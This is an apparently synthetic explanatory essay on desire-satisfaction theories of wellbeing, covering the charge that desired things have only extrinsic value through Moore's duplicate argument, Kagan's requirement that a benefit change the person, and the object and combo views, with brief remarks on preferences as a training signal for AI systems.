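# Desire-satisfaction theories of wellbeing, extrinsic value, and preferences as an objective for AI systems

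## What desire theories claim, and what "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" mean

Wellbeing, which philosophers also call welfare or prudential value, is how well a life goes for the person living it. A theory of wellbeing is an account of what ultimately makes a life go well for someone. According to desire-satisfaction theories, getting what one wants ultimately makes one's life go well. These theories rose to prominence in the twentieth century, among economists even more than among philosophers. They offer a reason to treat people's preferences as the measure of their good, as welfare economists do, and as developers of AI systems in effect do when they train a model on human choices and ratings. Critics object that something that is good only because somebody wants it has merely "extrinsic" value, since its value depends on its relation to a person who may change her mind. The seriousness of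 this objection depends on what "extrinsic" means, and writers on the subject use the word in more than one way.

Theories of wellbeing concern only what is good for the person whose wellbeing is in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates this with a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but it can still be an open question whether giving it was good for the giver.

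Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, sorted the answers into three kinds, and most philosophers have kept his sorting:

- Hedonistic theories: the best life for someone is the happiest one, which hedonists usually spell out as the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.
- Desire-fulfilment theories: the best life is the one that best fulfils the person's desires.
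- Objective list theories: certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of the good things include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent.

Hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories treat undetected deception differently. Suppose a man's friends deceive him for years and he never finds out, so his experience is just what it would have been with honest friends. A hedonist has no reason to call his life worse. A desire theorist says it is worse if he wanted not to be deceived. An objective list theorist may say it is worse whatever he wanted. The last two will often agree about the man, since hardly anyone wants to be deceived. But for the desire theorist, as Parfit notes, deception is bad for people because they do not want it, while for the objective list theorist, people do not want it because it is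 bad for them.

A theory of wellbeing should list the things that are good for people and explain what makes them good. If pleasant experiences were the only things people wanted for their own sake, a hedonist and a desire theorist could agree on the list, but they would still disagree about why those experiences are good. The objection that desired things have only extrinsic value concerns the explanation more than the list.

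### The simple desire theory

Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, begins with the simplest version of the theory, on which what is good in itself for a person is getting what she wants. Her life goes worse when something she wants to be true is false or does not come true. Most desire theorists add that stronger desires count for more.

On this account, the object of a desire is a state of affairs, which a "that" clause can describe. Someone who wants a bicycle, for example, desires that she have one. In *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2018) defines a person's desire for a state of affairs as satisfied just when she desires that it obtain and it does obtain.

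Under that definition, a desire can be satisfied without the person enjoying the result or even hearing of it. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what looks like a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, but they never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without his knowing. On the unrestricted theory, the cure makes Parfit's own life go better. He found this implausible and rejected the unrestricted theory for that reason. Some desire theorists accept the result, and others narrow the theory. They may count only desires about the person's own life, which has the awkward consequence that a devoted supporter gains nothing when her team wins. Or they may count only satisfactions the person is aware of, but then, as Heathwood points out, a spouse's affair does no harm as long as it stays secret.

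Nearly all desire theorists also count only desires for things a person wants for their own sake, leaving out desires for mere means. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her trip. She cancels the trip, and it snows. Her desire for snow is satisfied, but this does her no good. Heathwood suspects that this restriction has problems, though. A father may want to see top marks on his son's report card only for what they will lead to, yet it seems good for him when they arrive.

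"Good in itself" also needs separating from "good all things considered". Somebody longs for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating the pie is plainly against his interests, which looks like a counterexample. Heathwood replies that the pie satisfies one desire and frustrates many others, such as the desire not to feel sick and the desire to go on a hike. The simple theory can add these up. In the version that Parfit calls summative, each satisfied desire contributes a positive number that depends on its strength, each frustrated one a negative number, and the value of the life is the total:

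W = (sum of the strengths of satisfied desires) − (sum of the strengths of frustrated desires)

Suppose his desire for pie has strength 8, and the allergic reaction would frustrate three desires of strength 4 each. Eating the pie gives 8 − 12 = −4, and leaving it gives 12 − 8 = 4. On this theory, he should leave the pie, even though eating it, taken by itself, would have been good for him.

A desire theorist can ask which whole life a person most wants to lead, instead of adding up the satisfaction of their individual desires. The two methods can rank lives differently, because someone may prefer a life that contains less total satisfaction. Parfit thought the appeal to whole lives was more plausible.

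### Why the theory appeals

Much of the theory's appeal comes from the idea that a person's good cannot be alien to her. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 1986 that nothing is good for a person unless it is linked to something that appeals to him, or that would appeal to him "if he were rational and aware". Heathwood quotes this principle and adds that it is hard to believe we could benefit someone with things that leave her entirely unimpressed and always will. Knowledge and friendship seem good for everyone, which a desire theorist can explain by pointing out that almost everyone wants them. For the rare person who truly has no interest in them, it is at least as plausible that they would do her no good as that they would.

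Philosophers call Railton's principle the resonance constraint, and it is weaker than the desire theory. It makes a favourable attitude necessary for benefit, but it does not make wanting a thing sufficient. One can accept that a favourable attitude is necessary and still doubt that wanting is enough, as in the case of the stranger's cure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions hybrid theories on which certain things benefit people, but only people who want or enjoy them. These theories satisfy the constraint without being desire theories. The words "if he were rational and aware" further weaken the link between benefit and a person's actual desires, since the person may not care about what a perfectly informed version of them would want. James Griffin's example, also in Heathwood, is caviar, which someone with an educated palate would want but which would not benefit a man who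 has not acquired the taste.

Desire theories also have a good answer to a thought experiment that is a problem for hedonism. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give a person any experiences she liked, such as those of writing a great novel, without her knowing that they weren't real. Many people think that plugging in would be bad for them. A desire theorist can explain this by saying that they want to write a great novel, and the machine would only make them believe they were doing so.

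An old objection to desire theories is that they get the order of explanation backwards. People want to write a great novel because they think it is a good thing to do, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy their desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this point from Aristotle and concludes that, on reflection, desire-satisfaction is implausible as an account of what makes things good. The objection is strong for novels and friendships but much weaker for flavours of ice cream, where it is hard to find any goodness that comes before the liking.

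### From Hobbes to the economists' preferences

Ancient and medieval writers mostly brought up the desire theory to reject it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates' opponent Callicles defends it, holding that people should let their desires grow as large as possible and satisfy them all. Thomas Hobbes was more sympathetic, writing in *Leviathan* (1651) that each man calls good whatever he desires, and that nothing is good simply and absolutely. Heathwood says the first in-depth discussion may be Henry Sidgwick's in *The Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick saw that the theory works better if it refers to what a person would desire if she could perfectly foresee how getting it would turn out and feel. He did not adopt even this improved version, but it later inspired John Rawls, who in 1971 tied a person's good to the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on the facts.

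The theory became most firmly established in economics. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, still held the older utilitarian view that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He proposed measuring it with money, because what people will pay for a thing indicates how strongly they desire it, and the desire indicates the satisfaction they expect. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and kept the desires, so that satisfying the desires Pigou had used as evidence of welfare became what welfare is. In 1977 John Harsanyi stated this as the principle of "preference autonomy", that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual is that individual's own wants and preferences. The change made economists' work much easier, since pleasures are hard to measure and to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. That is a reason to use desires as a measure of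 welfare, but it does not support the claim that welfare is the satisfaction of desires.

Economists usually speak of preferences, which rank one option above another. A *stated preference* is what a person says she prefers, for example in a survey or rating, or by marking one of two answers from an AI system as better. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices or other behaviour, as when a shop concludes from her purchases that she likes one brand of coffee more than another. The two can conflict. A man may say that he would rather read in the evenings but watch television every night. The simple desire theory counts only what people want for its own sake. Most purchases and ratings concern means to other ends, so neither kind of preference is quite what the theory refers to.

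### Two distinctions in goodness

Philosophers long contrasted intrinsic value with instrumental value, as though every good thing had to have one or the other. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, an essay first published in 1983, argued that this treats two separate distinctions as one. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns where a thing's value comes from. A thing has intrinsic value because of its own properties alone, such as being round, and extrinsic value because of its relations to other things, such as being loved. The distinction between ends and means, or final and instrumental goods, concerns how people value things. They value an end for its own sake and a means for what it leads to.

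Two contrasts give four combinations.

| | People value it for its own sake | People value it as a means |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic: its value comes from its own properties alone** | An hour of pleasure, on a hedonist's view | A person whom somebody befriends only for her contacts |
| **Extrinsic: its value comes from its relations to other things** | A rare stamp; a dress that once belonged to Princess Diana | Money |

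The traditional contrast did not allow for the cases in the lower left cell. A collector may treasure a stamp for its own sake, with no thought of selling it, because it is rare, and its rarity depends on how few other stamps resemble it. Korsgaard's example is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which she thinks is good for its own sake in virtue of the part it plays in people's lives.

The upper right cell can be filled only because the columns describe how people treat things. On a common moral view, a person has worth in herself, but a schemer may still use her as a mere tool. If the columns described the value things actually have, the cell would be hard to fill. Langton observes in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* that a thing can be useful even if nobody treats it as useful, as penicillin was before its discovery, and that this value comes from its effects. A thing's effects are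 distinct from the thing itself, so instrumental value is one kind of extrinsic value. Langton uses a wedding ring to illustrate another kind. A man may value his ring for the sake of his marriage without regarding it as a means of producing anything.

Langton also separates valuing a thing from its having value. A miser foolishly values money for its own sake, and a child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake even though, Langton says, it has no value. Desire theorists will want to qualify the claim about the bear. It may be worthless to the world at large, but if the child wants it for its own sake, then on the simple theory having it is good for the child. Their view is distinctive in holding that what someone values for its own sake determines what is good for her. This puts the things people want in the lower left cell. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction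 in Value*, quote the passage in which Korsgaard allows for this possibility, "something which is extrinsically good yet valued as an end". Her example is a thing that is good because someone desires it for its own sake.

Not everyone has adopted these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, revised June 2025) concedes that "final value" is the more suitable name for the value a thing has for its own sake, but keeps "intrinsic" out of respect for tradition. It leaves open whether such value always rests on a thing's own properties. The two usages are easy to confuse. In the encyclopedia's terms, "desired things have only extrinsic value" means that they are good merely for the sake of something else. In Korsgaard's terms, it means that their value rests on a relation, and they may still be good for their own sake. Her terms suit the dispute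 over desire better. They use "intrinsic" for value from a thing's own properties and "final" for value as an end, so one can ask whether being wanted could be a source of final value without settling the answer by definition.

The same entry distinguishes what is good for someone from what is morally good. A villain's health may be good in itself for the villain but morally bad. Desire theories are about what is good for people, so a desire theorist need not hold that the world is better whenever somebody gets what he wants.

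### Three charges in one word

A woman wants her town's football club to survive, and wants it for its own sake. The club survives. A critic who says that this has "only extrinsic value" for her could be making any of three complaints.

In one sense, calling the value extrinsic means that it depends on a relation to a desirer. The club's survival is good for her because she wants it, and it would have done nothing for her if she had not cared. This is Korsgaard's sense of the word, and it accurately describes the desire theory for anyone who locates the good in the club's survival. Philosophers dispute whether it is also a criticism. G. E. Moore and, later, Shelly Kagan supplied the arguments that value resting on desire cannot be intrinsic. Some desire theorists avoid the description by rejecting what Van Weelden calls the object view, on which the basic good is the thing desired, in favor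 of the combo view, on which it is the combination of the desire and its satisfaction.

A critic may instead mean that the good lies outside the person. The club survives through the work of its treasurer and its bank, and its survival need not change anything in the woman's mind. Van Weelden points out that on the object view, everything good for someone could in principle lie outside her head, even though it is good for her only because of what goes on inside it. Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, classes both hedonism and desire theories as "subjectivism" because they define good ends by reference to some psychological state. They differ on where the good is located, since hedonism identifies it with a state of mind and desire theories identify it with whatever the desire is for.

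The remaining objection is that what a person desires is good for them only as a means to happiness. On this view, the club's survival is good for the woman only because it pleases her. Desire theorists must reject this, because they have already excluded things people want merely as means, and they hold that the other things people want are good for them in the most fundamental way.

A good can be open to some of the three complaints and not others. Suppose the woman emigrates and loses touch, so that she never learns what became of the club. Its survival can no longer be a means to her happiness, but on the simple theory it is still good for her. It also still lies outside her, and its goodness still depends on her wanting it. A man who wants an hour of calm for its own sake, and gets it, has a good that depends on his desire but lies entirely within him. For an objective list theorist,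 not being deceived is good for people even when they neither know nor care about it, so that good lies partly outside them and depends on no desire. A critic who objects only that a good lies outside the person is therefore also attacking many objective list theories, and should be ready to defend the view that only states of mind can be good for anyone.

Value that rests on desire is also contingent, in that it can lapse when the desire does. Heathwood describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but comes to dread the idea as the day approaches. Most people would say that the jump is no longer good for him. Value of other kinds can be contingent too. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen allow, against Moore, that even intrinsic value can vary, because an object's own properties can vary. For example, a ship may owe its value to a colour it might not have had.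 The skydiver's case differs in that nothing about the jump itself has changed, including the height and the view. When an hour of pleasure ends, the thing that was good is over, but the jump is still available to him on his birthday, just as he had pictured it.

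## The case that desired things have only extrinsic value

There are two main arguments for the charge that desired things have only extrinsic value. Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, argued that being wanted cannot give a thing intrinsic value. In his argument, value is extrinsic if it depends on the thing's relations to other things. Kagan (1992), in *The Limits of Well-Being*, argued that nothing benefits a person unless it makes a difference in her. His objection is that the supposed good lies outside the person.

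### Moore's exact duplicates

Moore concluded that people who insist goodness is "objective" really care about its being intrinsic. He considered the view that one type of human being is better than another merely because natural selection favours it. This view is objective, since it does not depend on anyone's feelings, but people who object to making goodness a matter of taste would object to it just as strongly. Moore thought this was because selection would have favoured the other type under different conditions, so the same type could be better in one world and worse in another. Accounts based on liking or wanting have the same feature.

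He called a kind of value intrinsic when a thing's own nature settles whether the thing has it, and in what degree. It follows that a thing cannot gain or lose such value while remaining exactly as it is, and that any exact duplicate must have the same amount. Philosophers now call this sort of dependence supervenience: facts of one kind cannot differ unless facts of another kind do. With the object view of desire in mind, on which the thing desired is itself the basic good, the argument runs as follows:

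1. A thing's value is intrinsic only if every exact duplicate of it, in any circumstances whatever, would have that value in the same degree.
2. Somebody's wanting a thing is no part of its own nature, so an exact duplicate could exist that nobody wants.
3. If a thing is good because somebody wants it, the unwanted duplicate lacks that goodness.
4. Therefore, the goodness a thing gets from being wanted is not intrinsic.

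By "any circumstances whatever", Moore meant that an exact duplicate of an intrinsically valuable thing must keep its value even in a universe with different laws of nature. This rules out two ways that being wanted might otherwise count as intrinsic. Everything people wanted might happen to be unique, leaving no duplicates to compare, or strict psychological laws might make every duplicate of a pleasing thing please everyone. Yellowness meets Moore's requirement, since any patch exactly like a yellow patch is yellow wherever it is, but a duplicate of a wanted thing might exist in a universe without the person who wants it. Appealing to the desires of better-informed people, as Sidgwick and Rawls did, does not help, because "anyone who saw this clearly would want it" is still a claim about how minds respond, and they might have responded otherwise.

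Some philosophers of Moore's day would have denied that an unwanted duplicate is possible, because they held that any difference in a thing's relations makes a difference to its nature. Moore replied that we could then know, without looking, that no patch of colour seen only by you is exactly like a patch seen only by me, but plainly nobody can know that without looking.

He believed that beauty and goodness are intrinsic kinds of value, but admitted that he did not know what sort of necessity ties them to a thing's nature, and he doubted that it was logical necessity. This does not weaken the case against desire, which requires only that being wanted fail the duplicate test. The argument therefore succeeds against the object view. To turn it into an objection, a critic must add that whatever is good for its own sake is good because of its own nature alone, a principle that Korsgaard, Rabinowicz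 and Dale Dorsey all reject.

### The isolation test

Moore had relied on that principle in his earlier work. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he proposed identifying which things have intrinsic value by imagining each existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. This test exposes things that people value only for their results. For example, a world containing only banknotes would be worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test fits the later definition, since presumably only value that rests on a thing's own properties could survive isolation.

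In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester (2023) uses Kagan's example of a man who wants the total number of atoms in the universe to be prime. To separate the number's being prime from anyone's desire for it, we can imagine a universe with a prime number of atoms and no minds. There seems to be nothing good about the number being prime in that universe. Another atom would make the number even without making the universe any worse.

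A desire theorist can fairly object that the prime number loses its goodness in this test because the test removes the desire that was supposed to make it good. Moore was also asking what is good, not what is good for someone, and the mindless universe contains nobody for whom anything could be good. We can repair the test by keeping the man in the imagined universe and removing only his interest in atoms. The prime number is still not good for him, so the repaired test confirms that its value for him depends on his wanting it, which the desire theorist already claimed.

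Moore also warned against reading too much into such results. According to his principle of organic unities, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. His example in *The Ideal* is the emotion proper to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which would be worth little in someone who was not conscious of the notes, though the emotion and the hearing together are worth a great deal. The combo view applies the same principle to desire, so a prime number of atoms could be worthless alone, while the combination of the number being prime and someone wanting it to be is good.

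### Kagan's requirement that a benefit change the person

Kagan's essay traces a debate in which philosophers first push the limits of wellbeing outward, from pleasure to other mental states and then to facts outside the mind, and afterwards decide that they have gone too far. The argument for retreating depends on what it is to benefit a person:

1. Something is of ultimate benefit to a person only if it makes a difference in her, which means a difference to her intrinsic properties.
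2. A person is just her body and her mind.
3. A desire about distant facts can come true without making any difference to the body or mind of the person who has it. Only her relations to the rest of the world differ.
4. Therefore, the satisfaction of such a desire is of no ultimate benefit to her.

The word "ultimate" matters because distant events often benefit people indirectly. A lottery draw in another city can make a ticket-holder rich before anything has changed in him, but the money benefits him only through its later effects. Kagan claims that the ultimate benefit must involve a change in the person. *Welfare and the Good Life* (2005), a blog post on his essay, quotes his reason, which is that otherwise "there would be nothing in it for him".

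The standard example is Parfit's stranger, who recovers without the knowledge of the man who wished him well. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas 2010) removes possible complications from the story. In this version, Parfit's wish is fairly mild and he soon forgets it. He never wanted to help with the cure or hear about it. The stranger recovers after Parfit's death, and the recovery affects no event in Parfit's life. The only change in Parfit is that it becomes true of him that a stranger he once wished well recovered. Philosophers call this a Cambridge change, meaning a change in which statements are true of something. Parfit's own example is that when he cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut. Nobody would say this harmed Confucius, and if Kagan is right, the stranger's recovery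 likewise does Parfit no good.

The stranger's recovery is a great good for the stranger, which may interfere with our judgement about Parfit's example. The atom example is a cleaner test because nobody else gains. Lukas compares two worlds that differ by a single atom. Suppose the number of atoms in the first world is prime and the second world has one more. Every prime above 2 is odd, so the number in the second world is even and not prime. In both worlds, the man wants the number of atoms to be prime. If his desire has a strength of 3, the summative formula adds 3 to the value of his life in the first world and subtracts 3 in the second. It is very hard to believe that his two lives differ in value by 6 because of one distant atom that he will never detect.

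These cases are nearly the only support for Kagan's requirement that a benefit make a difference in the person. According to Lukas, Kagan concedes that he has no argument for the requirement and simply finds it "overwhelmingly plausible". *Welfare and the Good Life* concludes that Kagan equivocates on what it means to "affect" someone. One way to develop this charge is to distinguish changing a person from mattering to how well she fares. Everybody agrees that a benefit must matter to how well she fares, but this truism doesn't imply that it must change her body or mind. Desire theorists can therefore accept the truism and still deny that a benefit must change her.

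Being "in her mind" is also different from being "intrinsic to her". Forrester treats awareness as a mental state that a person can be in only if what she is aware of is real. On that view, a woman who is aware of her friends' loyalty is in a mental state that a deceived woman cannot share, even if their brains and feelings match exactly. To keep his conclusion, Kagan would have to say that awareness is not wholly mental, or that only its inner part counts. He may well be entitled to say so, but the premise that a person is just a body and a mind does not establish that.

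### Being well off and having a life that goes well

Lukas objects to Kagan's argument on other grounds. He says that assessing someone's wellbeing means assessing how good her life is for her, and that her life is distinct from her. A person is probably a physical object, while a life is more like an event. He asks the reader to imagine an exact duplicate of herself as the only inhabitant of another universe. The duplicate has all her intrinsic properties but no children, house or books to read, so their lives are very different. Being in St. Louis when he wrote this was not an intrinsic property of Lukas, but he thinks it was an intrinsic property of his life. He thinks that wanting something that is in fact the case is likewise an intrinsic property of the life but not of the person. He can therefore agree with Kagan that wellbeing depends on intrinsic properties, but hold that they are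 properties of the life rather than the person.

Kagan had noticed this possibility in a footnote to the 1992 essay, where he wrote that being well off might be one thing and having a life that goes well another. In *Me and My Life*, Kagan (1994) argued that the two are different and that different standards may apply to them. A story by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, which Lukas retells, illustrates the difference. Judy spends thirty years building up an institution, partly for the good she believes it does and partly for her own glory. A month before her death it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide this from her and she dies content. On Kagan's distinction, the collapse made Judy's life go worse without making Judy herself any worse off.

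Kagan's distinction is easy to confuse with the more familiar one in David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time*, between how a person fares at a moment and how she fares over a longer period, such as a year or a whole life. Kagan's distinction applies to any length of time, including a single moment. On the afternoon of the collapse, for example, Judy was as well off as she had been that morning, although her life was now going much worse.

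Lukas's reply to Kagan depends on which relations are intrinsic to a life, and he admits he cannot say exactly which are. If all relations are, then Parfit altered the life of Confucius by cutting himself shaving. Lukas suggests that the full story of a life would include what the person wanted and whether those desires were satisfied. This is convincing in Judy's case, since any competent biographer would end with the collapse. It is much less convincing for the man who wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. His biographer might mention the wish, but would hardly think the story incomplete without the actual count.

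*Methods for Analyzing Well-Being* (2005), another blog post, leans towards Kagan's view that successes a person never hears of do not make her better off, but adds that someone who loved her would want her to succeed in life, "and not merely in their person". Judy's friends probably wanted both for her. They hid the news for her sake, and they must also have wished there were no such news to hide. A desire theorist will say both wishes were for Judy's wellbeing. Kagan can say that the first was for Judy and the second for her life, so her friends' affection does not settle which view is right.

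### Counting only desires about one's own life

Parfit responded to the case of the stranger by counting only desires about one's own life, a view he called the Success Theory. He illustrated this with an exile who can never again hear news of his children. On the Success Theory, if an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for the exile, however much he wanted them to flourish. But suppose he also wanted to be a successful parent, and his children's lives go wrong partly because of how he raised them, as when a son cannot find work because of the education his father chose. That is bad for the exile, even though he never learns of it, and even if it happens after his death.

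It is hard to say which desires are about one's own life. Lukas points out that Parfit could have wanted to live in a world where the stranger recovers, which is in a sense a desire about his own life. Parfit anticipated this kind of rewording. If the exile says he wants to live the life of someone whose children flourish, Parfit replies that this is not really a desire about his own life, and compares it to a Cambridge change. But the comparison gives Parfit less support than he needs. Nothing in the exile changes when his son fails to find work, so his failure as a parent is also a Cambridge change. That failure differs from the avalanche because it results from something the exile did.

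Perhaps, then, the desires that count are those a person acts on. James Griffin suggested that what matters are a person's central ends, on which the success of her life depends. A strong desire need not be a central end, since Lukas strongly wants the earth to stay in its orbit but isn't trying to achieve anything by it. Lukas therefore considers ends that a person both wants intensely and tries to bring about. In his test case, Parfit makes the stranger's recovery his great aim, says some encouraging words to him, enrols in medical school to learn how to help, and then chokes to death. Years later the stranger remembers the words, cheers up, takes his medicine and recovers. Lukas sees no reason why anyone who thought the original cure irrelevant to Parfit should think differently about this one. But Parfit has achieved something in this case, and that is a reason to think differently.

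Forrester offers a more extreme case, in which a deranged physicist devotes himself to experiments meant to make the number of atoms prime. Even if the number is prime, it is hard to believe that he has benefited greatly. Forrester is objecting to Hasko von Kriegstein's proposal that the benefit grows with the person's commitment to the goal. Someone who counts only achievements can reply that the physicist has achieved nothing unless his experiments made the number prime.

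Forrester has another case against the restriction itself. An author under a repressive regime wants above all for his book to be published and read. A friend smuggles the manuscript abroad, where it is a success, but the author never finds out. His desire is about his own life and it is satisfied, yet Forrester thinks he gains nothing because he does not know, which is also why Parfit gains nothing from the cure. Forrester proposes that a satisfied desire benefits a person only while she is aware that it is satisfied. In support, he describes someone whose desires are all satisfied but who believes that none of them are, and who is miserable every day. The example is not quite coherent, since almost anyone in that position would want not to be miserable, and that desire would be unsatisfied. Forrester grants that intuition alone cannot settle the author's case, and Parfit's judgement about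 the failed parent supports the opposite view.

Restricting the theory to desires about one's own life excludes the cases of the stranger and the atoms, though the boundary is blurred. It does not meet Kagan's requirement, because the author's success and the exile's failure make no difference to either man's body or mind. Anyone who accepts that requirement must therefore give up both the Success Theory and the simple theory, while those who reject it may wonder how much the restriction is needed. Lukas does without the restriction and accepts that the stranger's cure is good for Parfit. He observes that people have a huge number of desires over a lifetime, perhaps millions. On a summative theory, one mild wish would add almost nothing, which might explain why it seems to add nothing at all. That explanation does not work for the physicist, whose strongest desire is the one about the atoms.

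### Friendship and achievement

Kagan's requirement excludes much more than odd wishes about atoms. In an example Lukas takes from Thomas Nagel, a businessman is happy because he does not know that his family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him. Another man, whose family and colleagues are sincere, could match him in every detail of body and mind. If a benefit must make a difference in the person, the two men are equally well off. By the same reasoning, Judy would have been no better off if her institution had survived. Yet most people would count real love and achievement among the best things in a life.

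Kagan accepts the consequence and concludes that wellbeing may matter less than people suppose. In passages quoted in *Welfare and the Good Life*, he says that pursuing "external personal goods" will often be far more important than pursuing the internal goods that make up wellbeing. The post doubts that this would change anything in practice, since its author would go on promoting both kinds of good under new names. Desire theorists could indeed give up the word "wellbeing" and keep most of what they wanted to say, but the change would be more than verbal. Suppose a friend of the businessman is deciding whether to tell him the truth. On Kagan's view, the news would make the businessman worse off, and the friend could not defend telling him by saying that he was already badly off without knowing it.

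Kagan (2009) later explored a less restrictive view in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, that people are well off when they take pleasure in possessing objectively good things. If they must really possess those things, the businessman is worse off than his double, because the love he enjoys does not exist. This is hard to reconcile with Kagan's 1992 requirement, since the two men do not differ intrinsically.

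Friendship does much better on Moore's test. In *The Ideal*, he wrote that the most valuable things we know of are the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He regarded these as complex wholes. Imagining a friendship in isolation still means imagining both friends, so the test includes their relation to each other.

### What would follow if both arguments were sound

A shared friendship can therefore pass Moore's test but not be a benefit by Kagan's, since one friend's sincerity need not make any difference in the other. Conversely, an hour of calm that is good for a man only because he wants it passes Kagan's test but fails Moore's, since a duplicate he didn't want would do him no good. The number of atoms being prime fails both tests, while happiness, as hedonists understand it, passes both.

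If Moore is right, a thing that is good because somebody wants it has conditional value, which it loses when the desire ends. If Kagan is right, a desired thing that lies outside a person and makes no difference in her does not benefit her, though it may still make her life go better. Neither conclusion implies that desired things are good only as means. A prime number of atoms leads to nothing further for the man who wants it, so it must be either good for him simply because he wants it or not good for him at all. To show that friendships and novels are only means, a critic would have to identify the further good they lead to and argue that nothing else is fundamentally good for people. Hedonists argue this, but Moore thought it certain that pleasure is not the only good.

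## How desire theorists answer, by valuing the satisfaction or the thing desired

Moore's argument shows that being wanted cannot give a thing intrinsic value. Defenders of the combo view respond that the intrinsic value belongs to the combination of a desire and the thing that satisfies it. Defenders of the object view say the value belongs to the thing desired. They accept that this value depends on the desire, but they deny that a person's most basic goods must have intrinsic value.

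The difference is easy to miss. Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, a short essay in Swedish, illustrates it with people who want the rainforest to survive for its own sake. If it does survive, the valuable thing might be that these people get what they want, or it might be the forest's survival. Given what they want, they get it if and only if the forest survives, but they could have wanted something else. Rabinowicz believes his colleague Jan Österberg was the first to notice the difference. In their debate, *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg, 1996), Österberg defends the combo view and Rabinowicz the object view.

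They were writing about preference utilitarianism, a moral theory that bases the value of outcomes on everybody's preferences. They were asking what makes the world better, so not all of their arguments apply to the question of what makes a life better for the person living it. Van Weelden lists Heathwood and Lukas among the writers on wellbeing who defend the combo view, and he sides with Dale Dorsey in favour of the object view.

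### Building the desire into the good

Van Weelden's example is Evangeline, who wants to meet the actor William Shatner. Suppose she meets him. On the object view, the basic good for her is the meeting. On the combo view, it is the whole state of affairs "Evangeline wants to meet Shatner, and she meets him". The general form is "she wants p, and p".

The whole passes Moore's test. A duplicate of the meeting might be unwanted, but any duplicate of the whole would include the desire. Its value counts as intrinsic because, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen define them, a thing's internal properties include those it has through its relations to its own parts, such as a car's having four seats. Evangeline's desire is external to the meeting, but it is part of the whole, so the whole's value can depend on her desire without depending on anything outside the whole.

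On the combo view, every basic good lies at least partly within the person, but this does not answer Kagan's objection if a benefit must change the person who receives it. Whether the number of atoms in the universe is prime still makes no difference to the body or mind of the man who wants it to be.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a similar move in connection with Princess Diana's dress. Someone who doubts that the dress's history could give it final value may say that what really has value is the state of affairs in which a dress with this history exists, so that the history is internal to the valuable thing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this gets the explanation backwards, since if it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable. They also find it hard to say whether the good state of affairs is that the dress exists, that it goes on existing,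 or that nobody wilfully destroys it. Combo theorists avoid this second difficulty, because they can say exactly which state of affairs they mean. The first objection is more serious for them, because Evangeline, if asked what is so good about getting her wish, would presumably talk about Shatner.

Rabinowicz and Österberg suggest that each view goes with a different picture of the ideal moral judge. One is a benevolent spectator, who steps back from her own concerns and thinks it good that Evangeline gets what she wants, but has no particular wish for her to meet Shatner. The other is a participant, who sympathises with Evangeline so fully that she takes on her desire and finds the meeting itself attractive. In a comment on their paper, McNaughton and Garrard (1996) doubt that stepping back leads to the combo view, because a spectator who has stopped caring about any of the things people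 want has no obvious reason to keep caring that people get them.

McNaughton and Garrard think the combo view has a simpler source. Utilitarians hold that what matters is how well people fare, and on one account people fare well when their preferences are satisfied, whatever those preferences are for. This explanation suits a theory of wellbeing better than the appeal to the spectator does, because it starts from the question of what is good for people.

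### An objective list with one item

Van Weelden objects that Evangeline wants to meet William Shatner and need not want anything more complicated than that. She may not care about the combination of wanting to meet him and meeting him. Yet the combo view implies that this combination is basically good for her and that the meeting she wants is not.

This matters because desire theory is supposed to be the standard example of a subjective theory, one that makes a person's good depend on her own attitudes. Van Weelden considers two accounts of what such theories get right. He prefers the account that people can make things good for themselves by caring about them. Evangeline cannot do this on the combo view, since her desire gives the meeting no basic value of its own, and the combination is good for her whatever she thinks of it. The other account comes from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who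 holds that a theory is subjective if nothing can benefit a person unless she has a favourable attitude towards it. The combo view does not meet this condition either, because Evangeline may have no attitude towards the combination.

Van Weelden concludes that the combo view is an objective list theory with one item. On this view, satisfied desires are good for people whether or not people want to have them. Philosophers had already noticed that hedonism can be described in the same way, with pleasure as the only item. Some objective list theorists have also proposed adding desire-satisfaction to longer lists of goods. Treating desire-satisfaction as an item on a list raises the question of why it should be the only one.

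A combo theorist might try to restore the link to Evangeline's attitudes by adding that she must also want her desire to be satisfied. Van Weelden replies that this extra desire would alone explain why the satisfaction is good for her, which is the object view again at a higher level. The addition also threatens a regress. If satisfying her wish to meet Shatner is good only because she wants that wish satisfied, then satisfying this second wish is good only if she has a third wish about it, and so on.

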